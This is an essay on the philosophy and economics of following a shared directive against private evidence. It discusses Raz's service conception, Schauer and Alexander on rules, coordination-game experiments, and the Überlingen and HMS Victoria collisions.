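Coordination is the strongest case for Raz's view because the authority doesn't have to know more than its subjects. Even if the organiser knew nothing about the buildings, Ana and Ben would meet more often by treating the text as final than by each choosing a building. They would lose some of this benefit if each weighed the text against private evidence, because their evidence might differ.

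In the mild version, Ana and Ben do better if both always follow the text than if both act on their warnings. The text therefore passes Raz's test, and Ana should go to the hall even after seeing the lorry. This holds even if she can't ask anyone, because the comparison already includes the evenings when the organiser is wrong.

The harmful version is less straightforward because the best policy has one named volunteer stay away after a warning. If Ana is that volunteer, she complies better with the reasons that apply to her and Ben by using her own evidence, while Ben does so by treating the text as final. On Raz's account, the text could then bind Ben but not Ana.

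An organiser whom the volunteers usually ignore can't coordinate them, however good the organiser's judgement is. Political philosophers distinguish legitimate authority from *de facto* authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state has *de facto* authority when people generally obey it because many of them think it has legitimate authority. For a task like the volunteers', legitimate authority depends partly on *de facto* authority.

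Ana also has to know whether the organiser passes the test. Placani, in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises Raz's requirement that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. The requirement matters particularly when nobody can ask. Ana may know from experience that the organiser is right nine times in ten, but a new volunteer has no such experience. If the organiser's texts have recently become less reliable, neither of them can find out tonight.

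Stephen Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that Raz's test gives the wrong kind of reason. Ana and Ben would do better by accepting the surveyor's recommendations as binding, but the surveyor has no right to their obedience. Darwall agrees that legitimate directives can exclude other reasons, but he connects this to people being accountable to the authority, and better results alone don't make them accountable. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, also finds the test inadequate for political authorities.

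Raz later modified and defended his account in *The Problem of Authority*, adding that authority is justified only in matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. This condition explains why even a brilliant matchmaker can't order two people to marry, but it doesn't fully answer Darwall, because Ana and Ben don't need to decide for themselves which building to choose for a food stall.

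### When issuing a rule is rational but obeying it isn't

Schauer and the legal theorist Larry Alexander argue that the person who issues a rule and the person who must follow it can rationally disagree about whether to obey it. In Schauer's example, a parent tells a child to go to bed at nine, but the child wants to stay up until ten to help a friend with her homework. He takes his parent's greater experience into account and still concludes that he should stay up. The parent thinks the help is worth less than the child supposes and that disobeying tonight will lead him to disobey later with less justification. If each should act on their own best judgement, the child should stay up and the parent should try to stop him.

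In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) calls this the "asymmetry of authority". It arises because general rules cover cases they don't fit. When lawmakers set the driving age at sixteen, they know some younger people would drive responsibly and some older ones won't. They may still want police officers to apply the rule in every case, because officers who could make exceptions would often make the wrong ones.

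In *The Questions of Authority*, Schauer illustrates this with a thousand cases in which a law prohibits an official from doing something. Ideally, the official would break the law in 40 of them. If officials may decide for themselves, they break it in 100 cases, but only 30 of those are among the 40. They break it wrongly 70 times and obey it wrongly 10 times, making 80 mistakes. If the penalties are severe enough that officials always obey, they make only 40 mistakes.

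Schauer assumes that all mistakes are equally bad, and acknowledges that this is crude. If wrongly obeying is more than two and a third times as bad as wrongly disobeying, then with his figures, officials should be free to decide for themselves. The mild and harmful versions of the food bank case also differ in how bad wrongly obeying is compared with wrongly disobeying.

Alexander (1991), in *The Gap*, argues that the conflict is built into rules. A lawmaker can't avoid it by adding "unless the reasons for following this rule are outweighed", because that would tell people to judge every case for themselves and leave the rule with almost no value. Alexander also asks why people who are too fallible to judge particular cases should be trusted to make rules, and answers that rule-makers may have more expertise or better conditions for deciding. For example, the organiser might choose a building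 at noon with the whole week's bookings to hand, while Ana has to decide in a moving van.

The same gap can appear even if nobody reasons badly. As we saw, ten indispensable volunteers in the harmful version do better if they always follow the instruction than if each stays at home after a warning, so an organiser choosing between these two rules should tell everyone to follow. But if Ana gets a warning and expects the other nine to follow, she should stay at home, and so should anyone else in her position.

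The group can avoid this particular conflict by naming one dissenter, because then nobody has a reason to depart from the policy. A better rule can therefore sometimes close the gap, but not when the issuer can't predict who will have useful evidence or what that evidence will look like.

Schauer also considers letting officials go unpunished if breaking the rule turns out for the best, but punishing them very heavily if it doesn't. They would then break the rule only when they were nearly certain. Alexander objects that too many people might still break it wrongly, and that punishing people for honest mistakes is hard to accept. An advantage for Ana is that the organiser doesn't need to be reachable tonight. But the scheme would penalise her on more than half of the evenings when she stays away after a warning, even when staying away is the better choice.

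Replying to critics in *The Rules of Jurisprudence*, Schauer (1991) agrees with Alexander that the gap is "essentially unbridgeable". Almeida Ribeiro (2018), in *Between Legality and Anarchy*, accepts that it is real but thinks people can manage it. Still, in a 1997 article that Alexander (2026) recalls, Alexander and Schauer argued for obeying Supreme Court interpretations that one believes to be mistaken, rather than following one's own reading of the law. Jefferson, Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt had rejected that position.

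### Directives as evidence

The legal philosophers Donald Regan and Heidi Hurd doubt that a directive gives people a new reason to act in the way Raz describes. In *Reasons, Authority, and the Meaning of “Obey”* (1990), Regan develops the idea of an *indicator-rule*, which people follow because it is a good guide to what they already have most reason to do. Hurd argued in *Challenging Authority* (1991) that law can at best be a source of reliable advice. According to Alexander, she also pointed out that an objectionable law may give people no more reason to obey when a democracy enacts it than when a dictator imposes it.

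On this view, the organiser's text matters to Ana only as evidence about the building and about where Ben will be. She can include both in her estimates of p and q and compare the result with her following threshold. She can do this without owing the organiser anything, just as two diners can follow a coin toss without having a duty to obey it.

Critics have made similar arguments against exclusionary reasons. Hurd (2018) notes in *Exclusionary Rules* that Alexander's gap casts doubt on the concept. Himma (2024) argues in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* that people never need such reasons when they deliberate. If Ana gives the text its proper weight as evidence and correctly predicts what Ben will do, she doesn't seem to need a further reason to ignore the lorry.

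Raz would answer that she may be unable to do this reliably. He argues from error rates that someone who weighs an authority's judgement against her own will do worse than someone who defers, unless she has independent evidence about who is right. He also argues that people may not recognise that they have a coordination problem, or may disagree about how to solve it. An authority can settle such questions only if people accept its answer even when they would have given a different one.

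A defender of Raz could add that Ben is predictable because he treats the text as final. If he reconsidered it every time he saw something odd, Ana would have to guess what he had seen and what he made of it. Regan and Hurd can accept that Ben's attitude is useful and still deny that Ana needs to share it, since she only has to predict what he will do. But if Ben is also only predicting what she will do, their confidence in each other may be fragile.

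The two views often support the same action and differ mainly over what Ana owes. If she stays away in the harmful version after weighing all her evidence correctly, Regan and Hurd have no reason to say she disobeyed anyone with a right to her obedience. Raz could say the same if the organiser's authority doesn't extend to her in this case. If it does, then on his view she has done wrong, even though she expected to prevent harm.

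### What members owe each other

Ana may instead have a duty to Ben. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert illustrates this kind of duty with two people on a walk together. If one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to object, while a stranger who happened to be walking alongside would not be.

Gilbert explains the difference with what she calls a *joint commitment*. People make one when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others, and this is common knowledge among them. They are then committed to doing something as a body, and each owes it to the others to do her part. Because they made the commitment together, no one can cancel it alone unless they have agreed otherwise.

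Suppose Ana and Ben both replied "see you there" in the group chat. On Gilbert's account, they are now committed to meeting at the hall, and Ana can't release herself just because she has seen a lorry. When they joined the food bank, they may also have made a more general commitment to accept the organiser's directions. In that case, the organiser's authority rests on what the volunteers owe each other and doesn't require the organiser to know more than they do.

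If Ana and Ben can't talk, they can remain committed to a plan that neither still wants. Suppose both have seen the lorry and would happily switch to the school. Each would release the other if asked, but the commitment to the hall stands because neither has said so. Ana could reason that Ben would agree to switch if he knew what she knows, but she would still be bound because he hasn't actually agreed.

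They could have dealt with this beforehand by agreeing that anyone who gets a warning may stay at home, or that both will go to the school if the hall is shut. A member who then departs from the text is still doing what they agreed. Their exact commitment also matters. If they promised each other to feed people tonight, Ana doesn't break that promise just by deciding that the hall is a bad place to do it.

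According to Gilbert, the obligations a joint commitment creates are not moral requirements in themselves, and other reasons can outweigh them. So Ana might be right to stay away from the unsafe hall and still owe Ben an explanation for leaving him there with the tables.

One objection is that Ben's reliance on Ana explains her duty just as well. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people who act together usually have obligations to each other because each has encouraged the others to rely on them. But two singers could agree to perform a duet while making clear that either may stop at any time, and they would then be acting together without owing each other a performance.

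Alexander describes a similar doubt about promises. On one view he discusses, a promise creates a moral reason only if the promised act would otherwise be morally indifferent, setting aside the effects of reliance. Someone who promises to steal a dime has no obligation to steal it, no matter how many people she has promised. If agreements work this way, "see you there" could oblige Ana to go to one of two equally good buildings but could not strengthen the case for going to a dangerous one.

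The two explanations give different answers if Ben has also seen the lorry and gone to the school. He isn't relying on Ana to be at the hall, so on the reliance view she does him no wrong by staying away. On Gilbert's account, they have both broken their commitment. The reliance view seems more plausible here, because neither seems to have anything to complain about. Gilbert's view does better when Ben suspects that Ana won't come but goes to the hall anyway. He has hardly relied on her, yet he still seems entitled to ask where she was.

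### Where the duty stops

Even writers who give great weight to rules allow exceptions when following one would do terrible harm. Schauer imagines officials who must follow the rules unless doing so would produce horrors like those that led the Nuremberg courts to reject the defence of following orders. He calls this exception the "Nuremberg rider". It would almost never apply, so the officials would normally behave as if it did not exist.

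An unsafe ceiling is much less extreme, but it threatens people who never agreed to let the organiser decide what risks they would take. Ana and Ben can't reduce what they owe the crowd by making a commitment to each other. It is harder to say how sure Ana must be that the ceiling is unsafe. A 47% chance would release her from most of the duties described here, because the harm is serious and she can prevent it by staying at home, but a one-in-a-million chance would not, since almost any building carries some such risk.

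An issuer also has authority over only certain matters. Raz notes that a mistake about the limits of an authority's powers can make its decision void, while other mistakes may leave it binding. The organiser can choose between the hall and the school but can't authorise Ana to break into a neighbour's garage for more tables. Ana can recognise this without knowing the state of either building, and so can Ben, because he has the same text.

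Finally, an instruction can defeat its own evident purpose. Schauer's example is a restaurant with a "no dogs allowed" rule that admits a well-behaved guide dog. Making this exception seems to claim less authority than extending the rule to bears and pigs, though he warns that this appearance may mislead. He also distinguishes consulting the purpose of one rule from deciding what would be best overall. A waiter still serves the rule's purpose by admitting the guide dog because it won't disturb anyone, but not by admitting a noisy dog because its owner looks sad.

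If the hall has burned down, Ana can safely conclude that the organiser didn't want a stall in the ruins. Going to the school goes further, because it means choosing a new place on the organiser's behalf. Ben can make the same choice if the school is the only other building and he also knows about the fire. If there were three other buildings, they could both be right to ignore the instruction and still fail to meet.

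## Do people follow shared signals they have reason to doubt?

In the mild version, Ana should go to the hall even if she is certain it is wrong, as long as Ben is at least 71% likely to follow the organiser's text. Economists have measured how often people follow shared recommendations in simple games played for money. In most of the experiments described here, people followed between two-thirds and four-fifths of the recommendations, which would put Ben close to the 71% threshold.

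But Ben may not behave like these players, because in many of the experiments the recommendations came from a random draw. They contained no claim about the world, so they couldn't be mistaken the way the organiser's text can be. Players could doubt only whether the other player would obey and whether the plan was worth following.

### Will the other player obey?

Several of these experiments use Chicken, the earlier game of two firms deciding whether to expand. Each player can push ahead or hold back. *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (Cason and Sharma, 2007) uses a version in which a player who pushes ahead alone gets 48 and leaves the other with 9. They get 39 each if both hold back and 3 each if both push ahead. Three times in four, the recommendation was for one player to push ahead and the other to hold back, and the rest of the time it was for both to hold back. Each player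 heard only her own part. These recommendations form a correlated equilibrium, in which players average about 31 each if both obey, compared with about 20 in the usual equilibrium where both choose at random.

Duffy and Feltovich (2010) found in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* that people followed roughly 80% of these recommendations but were reluctant to follow some of them. A player might disobey because she doubts that the other player will obey, or because she cares what the other player earns. To separate these explanations, Cason and Sharma had people play against robots that always obeyed, and the people then followed the recommendations. But using robots also removed the person whose earnings a player might care about, so in a further treatment the robot's earnings went to another person. People still followed the recommendations, which suggests that their earlier reluctance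 came from not knowing what the other player would do.

A player told to hold back knows there is a 60% chance that the other player has been told to push ahead. If the other player is sure to obey, the player told to hold back can expect a payoff of 21 whether she obeys or not. If there is any chance that the other player will ignore the recommendation, she does slightly better by pushing ahead.

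A reliable partner doesn't always make people more likely to follow a shared signal. Aldama, Draganoff and Pahwa (2024), in *An experiment in the role of identity in fostering coordination*, recruited 838 people online to play a single round of Chicken. A player who pushed ahead alone got 50 points and left the other with 10. They got 40 each if both held back and nothing if both pushed ahead. Participants first chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, then played with someone who shared their taste, someone who didn't, someone they knew nothing about, or a computer that would always follow the signal. The instructions explained that following it paid off if the other player would follow it too.

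About 74% of participants followed their recommendation, and the type of partner made no measurable difference. A shared taste in painting is a weak bond, so this doesn't rule out an effect of stronger ones. More surprisingly, when the partner was a computer, only about half of the participants told to push ahead did so. They could count on the computer to hold back, so obeying would get them 50 points and disobeying only 40. Aldama and colleagues suggest that some may not have understood or believed that the computer would obey, and the extra 10 points were worth only 33 cents.

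Participants were also about 20 percentage points more likely to obey when told to hold back than when told to push ahead. Holding back guarantees at least 10 points, while pushing ahead can leave a player with nothing. People who don't quite trust the other player may prefer the safer action whatever the recommendation.

### Plans that people don't want to follow

Duffy and Feltovich tested whether people obey any recommendation an experimenter gives them. Their 192 subjects, mostly undergraduates, played 20 rounds of Chicken with recommendations and 20 without. A player who pushed ahead alone got 9 and left the other with 3. Each got 7 if both held back and nothing if both pushed ahead. Each subject received recommendations from one of four plans and knew how often the plan would recommend each combination of actions.

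| Plan | Correlated equilibrium? | Average payoff if both obey | Followed, all rounds | Followed, last five rounds | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pushes ahead, the other holds back | Yes | 6.0 | 67% | 70% | 50% |
| "Good": as above, but both hold back a third of the time | Yes | 6.3 | 73% | 76% | 53% |
| "Bad": as in the first plan, but both push ahead a fifth of the time | Yes | 4.8 | 54% | 53% | 48% |
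| "Very good": both hold back 80% of the time | No | 6.8 | 60% | 51% | 58% |

The last column shows how often people's choices would match their recommendations over all rounds if they ignored the recommendations and played the usual random equilibrium, which is worth 5.4.

The "very good" plan would pay players the most if everyone obeyed it. But a player told to hold back knows that the other player has probably been told the same, so she can gain by pushing ahead. Players learned to ignore these recommendations.

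The "bad" plan is more relevant to Ana. Obeying it is a player's best choice if the other player obeys, but when both are told to push ahead, obeying gives them the worst outcome in the game. When one player is told to push ahead, there is a one-in-three chance that the other has been told the same. People followed the plan's recommendations little more often than chance would predict.

Weak incentives can't explain this. If the other player always obeys, obeying the "bad" plan earns a player 1.4 points more per round on average than disobeying it, compared with 1.0 for the "good" plan. Players may have expected others to reject a plan that left everyone worse off. If so, they were right, because so many disobeyed that following the plan brought no clear benefit. Ben might likewise ignore a text that seems a poor plan to him, even without evidence that it is mistaken, and Ana should allow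 for this when she estimates q.

Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people typically follow recommendations only if they form a correlated equilibrium and improve on what the players could get without them. Even under the "good" plan, which met both conditions, players averaged 5.4 points per round, about the same as without recommendations, because they did not follow roughly a quarter of them.

It may also help if each player knows what the other has been told. Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, compared two plans with 48 people each. A player who pushed ahead alone got 17 and the other player got 11. Each got 14 if both held back and 2 if both pushed ahead. Under one plan, one player was always told to push ahead and the other to hold back, so each could infer what the other had heard. Under the other plan,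 both were sometimes told to hold back, so a player told to hold back couldn't be sure what the other had heard. Players who obeyed got 14 on average under either plan.

People followed 78% of recommendations under the first plan and 72% under the second, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference was clearer for recommendations to hold back, which people followed 88% and 75% of the time. But a player who ignored such a recommendation could expect to lose 9 points under the first plan and only 3 under the second, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from knowing what the other player had heard.

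### When private evidence conflicts with a public signal

Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, came closer to Ana's problem by giving people private evidence that could conflict with a shared signal. Their 288 subjects, mainly students in Strasbourg, played a two-person version of Morris and Shin's model. In each round, a computer paired the players at random and drew a hidden number between 50 and 450 for each pair. Both players saw the same public hint, and each also saw a private one, but they couldn't communicate. Every hint was within 10 of the hidden number, and all errors in that range were equally likely.

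Each player then chose a number. In one version, she started with 200 points and lost the square of her distance from the hidden number plus the square of her distance from the other player's number. This corresponds to r = 0.5 in the Morris–Shin formula, where r is the weight on matching others. In other versions, only the hidden number mattered (r = 0), the hidden number counted three times as much as matching (r = 0.25), or only matching mattered (r = 1).

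The table shows the average weight players gave the public hint, with the rest going to the private one. Where there are two figures, they are for the first and second halves of the rounds. The control sessions used a different order of games, with pure matching last.

| Importance of matching (r) | Predicted weight | Main sessions | Control sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
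| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.51, 0.52 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.59, 0.56 | 0.52, 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.77 | 0.80, 0.82 |

When only the hidden number mattered, people weighted the two hints about equally, as they should. When matching mattered as well, they moved towards the public hint, but by much less than Morris and Shin's model predicts. With r at 0.25 or 0.5, they gave it an eighth to a half of the extra weight the model predicts. With r at 0.25, their choices did not differ reliably from those they made when matching didn't matter.

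In the earlier delivery example, Ana would arrive at 6:30 if she cared only about the delivery. In the model, she would arrive at 6:20 if r were 0.5. Someone who behaved like the average player in the second half of the main sessions would arrive at about 6:26.

Players didn't get closer to the prediction as they practiced this game. Practicing pure matching beforehand may have helped, since players who had done so gave the public hint more weight when r was 0.5, at least at first.

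In the pure matching game, the private hint was useless. In theory, players could follow any shared rule, but copying the public hint is the obvious one, and two players who both did so would get the full 100 points every time. Only 35% of choices in the main sessions matched the public hint exactly, and players averaged 77 points, compared with 61% and 88 points in the control sessions.

Ana and Ben face a similar task in the mild version, where the best policy is for both to ignore their warnings. To test whether the private hint did harm, Cornand and Heinemann at first gave six of the control groups only the public hint. These groups averaged 92 points, then 88 when they later received both hints. The difference was too small to be reliable, and the players had gained experience in between. Cornand and Heinemann regard another experiment, by Fehr and colleagues, as much better evidence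 that irrelevant private information makes matching harder.

### Why people give the public signal too little weight

One explanation is that people don't think enough steps ahead. The predicted weight comes from the chain of adjustments described earlier. When r is 0.5, the chain starts at 0.5, for a player who ignores her partner, and rises to 0.625, then 0.656, and so on towards 0.667. Most groups' average weights fell between 0.5 and 0.625, as if some players ignored their partners and others assumed that their partners ignored them.

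People may also misjudge what others believe. Cornand and Heinemann asked players to estimate the hidden number and then predict their partner's estimate. In the delivery example, Ana should expect Ben's estimate to be about quarter past six. Players' answers were equivalent to predicting 6:26 in the control sessions, where these questions came before any matching game, and 6:17 in the main sessions, where the questions came last. People therefore seem to overestimate how closely others' beliefs resemble their own private evidence.

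In their journal article, *Measuring agents’ reaction to private and public information in games* (2013), Cornand and Heinemann attribute the low weight on the public signal to this mistake. Their working paper suggests that the mistake is only part of the explanation. In it, they calculated how each group would have played if its members had made this mistake but otherwise reasoned perfectly. In 22 of 24 groups, players relied on their private hints even more than the calculation predicted.

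Inattention may contribute too. *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition* reports an experiment in which players also had to acquire information. The wish to match others affected their attention and their choices in the direction theory predicts, but again by less than predicted. The researchers attribute the shortfall to limited reasoning and too little attention to the public signal.

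Players also lost little by choosing the wrong weight. If a player's partner gives the public hint a weight of 0.56, as people did in the second half of the main sessions, her best weight is 0.64. If she used 0.56 herself, she would lose about one point per round out of an expected 170 or so, and if she ignored her partner completely, she would lose less than three. Ana can't choose a point between the two buildings, so if she misjudges Ben in the mild version, they may feed nobody. Ana and Ben therefore have a much stronger reason to think about each other than these players had to think about their partners.

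Giving the public signal less weight than predicted can even help a group that gains nothing from acting alike. In Morris and Shin's model of such a group, a more precise announcement can do harm, but Cornand and Heinemann show that this can't happen if everyone stops at the second step of the reasoning. Volunteers who really need each other to unload a delivery, however, do worse if they hold on to their own estimates. With r at 0.5 and equally precise information, the group loss we calculated earlier would rise from 0.33 at the best weight to 0.35 at a weight of 0.56. The increase is small, but again only because they can adjust their arrival times by a few minutes.

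### How an issuer loses credibility

Unlike the games so far, the one in *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) had an issuer with a record to protect, an advisor who stayed with the same five investors for 20 rounds. In each round, an investor could keep 7 points or put them into a joint project. Those who invested got one point for each person who invested, plus the project's quality, a number from 0 to 5. If the quality was 4, for example, each investor got 9 points if all five invested, but someone who invested alone got only 5. If it was 2 or lower, investing couldn't earn them more than keeping the points, even if all five invested.

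Only the advisor received an estimate of the project's quality, and the estimate was sometimes wrong. She could recommend investing or not investing. She usually earned 10 points if everyone invested and 2 otherwise, even when the project was bad for the investors, but if the quality was 0, she earned 10 only if nobody invested. An investor who was told to invest therefore had to consider whether the advisor was mistaken or putting her own interests first, and whether the other four investors would follow the advice.

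Advisors were more cautious than their short-term interests required. They usually didn't recommend projects that were certain to harm investors, and often didn't recommend profitable ones that needed nearly everyone to take part. This caution helped them later, because investors were more likely to follow advisors who made fewer recommendations to invest. When advice lost money, investors became less willing to follow the next recommendation, even if the advice had failed only because too few people followed it.

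This last finding suggests a harm that our calculations for a single evening leave out. Suppose the hall is safe, but Ana sees the lorry and stays away. The stall can't open, and Ben may blame the organiser's text. If he is then less likely to follow next week's text, Ana has lowered q for future evenings, when the organiser may well be right. If she instead follows a text that is wrong, the bad result will also damage the organiser's credibility, though that damage may be deserved.

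When investors in a new group could see an advisor's history, they were less likely to follow her if she had given her previous group more bad advice. Making the advisor's estimates more accurate helped by far the most.

In another treatment, Cooper and colleagues replaced the advisor with a program that recommended investing unless its estimate of the quality was 0. Investors knew the program followed a fixed rule but not what the rule was. They earned less than they did with human advisors. In 41% of rounds, they did not all make the same choice, compared with 22% to 34% in the other treatments.

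Investors also responded strongly to an advisor's recommendations even when they had received the same estimate as she had. Her recommendations gave them no new information about the project, but helped them predict what the other investors would do.

### What if the players could ask?

In one treatment, Cooper and colleagues let advisors report their estimates along with their recommendations. This helped much less than giving advisors more accurate estimates. It is the closest any of these experiments comes to allowing clarification, but the advisors decided what to report, and investors couldn't ask them about a recommendation that looked wrong. None of these experiments compares people who can question the issuer with people who can't, so they don't show how losing that option changes behaviour.

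An experimenter could test this with the food bank game. Players would receive a recommendation that was sometimes mistaken, and some would also receive a private warning. The experimenter would vary whether neither player, one or both heard a truthful answer from the issuer. By our earlier calculation for the mild version, only an answer that both players hear should change what they do. But the players in Cornand and Heinemann's experiment had trouble ignoring a private hint even when it was useless, so many people might act on an answer that only they heard and end up at the right building alone.

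## What happened when crews followed or broke a doubtful signal?

Pilots and naval officers have faced choices similar to those in the economists' games, but with lives at stake instead of a few dollars, and sometimes with only seconds to decide. In the three accidents below, the right action for one crew depended on what another was about to do.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots and a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board were flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs what happened largely from the flight recorders.

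Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of controllers. Its computers track nearby aircraft through their transponders and recalculate every second how soon each will be at its closest. If a collision threatens, each crew first hears a warning to look for traffic and then a *resolution advisory*, such as an instruction to climb or descend. The two aircraft's computers coordinate their advisories so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so its crew got the advisory to descend.

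The last fifty seconds went as follows:

- **21:34:42.** Both crews hear the traffic warning.
- **21:34:49.** The controller notices the conflict and tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. The instructor in command of the Tupolev orders the descent before the controller has finished speaking.
- **21:34:56.** TCAS issues its advisories, "descend" in the Boeing and "climb" in the Tupolev. Both aircraft start to descend.
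- **21:34:59.** The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS is telling them to climb. The instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down, and the copilot asks, "Descend?"
- **21:35:03.** The controller, who has had no reply, repeats his instruction. The instructor acknowledges it.
- **21:35:10.** TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster, and they do.
- **21:35:19.** The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear them.
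- **21:35:24.** TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster. The copilot again says that the advisory is to climb.
- **21:35:32.** The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board die.

Either of two plans could have prevented the collision. The controller wanted the Tupolev to pass below the Boeing, which he expected to stay level. If the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev descended, they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. The TCAS plan was for the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The aircraft collided because the crews followed different plans and both descended. Splitting over which signal to follow brought the aircraft together, whereas at the food bank it leaves the volunteers in different places.

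An advisory to climb normally means that the other aircraft, if it also has TCAS, has an advisory to descend, so the Tupolev crew could have inferred what the Boeing crew had been hearing. The Boeing crew would then probably either obey or do nothing. Climbing would have been safe if they obeyed, and would have opened a gap of several hundred feet if they stayed level. Descending was safe only if they did not obey. The Tupolev crew therefore had a good reason to climb even if they trusted the controller completely, because he had given the Boeing no instruction.

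The BFU could not determine why the instructor kept descending. It suggested that he may have greatly trusted controllers, doubted that an advisory allowed him to depart from their instructions, or not known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite advisory. His airline's manual described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions, but also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory. Under international procedures, advisories were meant to assist pilots, who remained free to use their own judgement.

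The copilot, who doubted the descent, had no assigned role on that flight and was sitting behind the pilots. He could ask the instructor, but only someone who spoke to the controller could have told him about the conflict. The crew had 36 seconds between the first advisory and the collision. The BFU concluded that stopping to clarify an advisory with a controller may use up the time a crew needs to avoid the other aircraft.

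The controller was also hard to reach. He was working alone at two workstations and on two radio frequencies while his colleague rested. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger more than two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through to Zurich by phone. The Zurich controller received no automatic notice of the advisories. He also told the Tupolev crew to look for the other aircraft ahead and to their right, when it was to their left.

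He repeated the instruction because nobody had acknowledged it. He had learned nothing new about the Boeing, but the repetition seemed to the crew to confirm the first instruction. Similarly, if the organiser texts Ana "church hall, please!" because she hasn't replied, that text gives her no new evidence that the hall is open.

### How the rule changed

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow resolution advisories even if a controller told them otherwise before, during or after the advisory. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, changed its procedures to require this. Pilots must now follow an advisory immediately, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

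The rule puts TCAS above the controller even though a controller can see more of the sky and plan further ahead. By the time an advisory comes, the controller's plan has already failed or is about to, and only TCAS gives both crews matching instructions. Each crew can obey safely only if it can count on the other not to do the opposite. The BFU therefore argued that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere comply. Letting pilots follow whichever source they trusted more would bring back the uncertainty that the paired advisories are meant to remove.

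A pilot's view of the other aircraft is also poor grounds for an exception. The aircraft were approaching each other at about 710 knots, and the crews had nothing to judge height or distance by in the dark. The Tupolev crew saw the Boeing more than half a minute before the collision, and their navigator thought it would pass beneath them. Neither crew could have seen how close they were until the last few seconds.

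Even a good rule can fail if one crew breaks it, so engineers also changed the software. TCAS could already reverse a pair of advisories, but only after the aircraft had moved more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. At Überlingen the two aircraft descended together, less than 100 feet apart, and TCAS did not reverse the advisories. A later version, which the European Union has required since December 2015, better detects when one aircraft is moving against its advisory and can then reverse the instructions to both.

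The BFU also recommended a system that would send advisories to controllers automatically. International procedures already prohibited controllers from changing an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported an advisory, but this protection worked only if the pilot had time to report it and the controller heard him.

### HMS Victoria, 1893

On 22 June 1893, eleven ships of the British Mediterranean Fleet were steaming in two columns off Tripoli, in what is now Lebanon. Vice-Admiral Sir George Tryon led one column in *Victoria*, and his deputy, Rear-Admiral Albert Markham, led the other in *Camperdown*. Tryon planned to reverse the fleet's course by turning both columns inwards through 180 degrees.

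The columns were 1,200 yards apart. Each ship needed about 800 yards to turn around, so two ships turning inwards at the same time needed at least 1,600 yards to avoid a collision. Officers on *Victoria* had told Tryon that the distance was too small. He agreed to increase it, but later signalled for 1,200 yards, and when two of them asked whether he meant it, he curtly confirmed that he did.

When the signal to turn went up, Markham could not see how the fleet could carry it out safely. He held back the flag that would show he had understood, and intended to signal his doubts to Tryon. The fleet was heading for the shore and would soon have to turn. Tryon then asked him by semaphore, in view of other ships, "What are you waiting for?", and Markham ordered the turn.

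He later told the court martial that he had decided Tryon must be planning to take *Victoria* around the outside of his column. Other officers said they had expected or hoped that Tryon would give a new order at the last minute. *Victoria*'s captain asked Tryon three times for permission to reverse the engines and waited until he gave it, which was too late to prevent the collision. *Camperdown*'s ram tore into *Victoria*, which capsized about thirteen minutes later. Tryon and 357 others died. The ships further back had more time and avoided hitting each other, though one came within about 50 yards of *Victoria*.

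This order was dangerous because both leaders obeyed it. If *Victoria* had turned while *Camperdown* held its course, *Victoria*'s turning circle would have left about 400 yards between the ships. As in the harmful version of the food bank example, a member who was sure the order was wrong could have protected everyone by not following it.

Markham had an even safer option, which was to keep withholding his acknowledgement. Three years earlier, Tryon had ordered the same manoeuvre in another exercise, but cancelled it when the officer in Markham's position did not acknowledge the signal in time. Withholding acknowledgement could stop both columns before either turned, whereas quietly ignoring an order leaves others to act on it. Waiting was risky because the fleet was running out of sea, but it showed Tryon, the only person who could resolve the doubt, that there was one.

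Markham could have asked, since he had flags, semaphore and a few minutes, and Tryon had even signalled a question to him. He didn't because he expected a bad reception. Tryon was a strict commander who rarely explained himself, he had already brushed aside his own staff, and a further delay would have meant defying him in front of the fleet. The group had open channels for clarification, but in practice it could get almost no clarification through them. An issuer who wants to know whether members can really ask has to look at how the last person who asked was treated.

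Markham may also have taken Tryon's message as evidence that the order was sound. The message showed that Tryon still wanted the turn, but not that he had reconsidered the distance. Like the controller at Überlingen, Tryon repeated himself because he had received no acknowledgement.

The mistake was clear in Raz's sense, because anyone who knew the turning circles could spot it without redoing the admiral's planning. But each officer who spotted it assumed that Tryon had spotted it too and had a plan. Some historians think he did. His signals included the words "preserving the order of the fleet", which could mean that one column should pass outside the other, and he and Markham may each have expected the other to take the wider turn. But witnesses told the court that Tryon had said after the collision that it was all his fault, which fits a simple miscalculation better.

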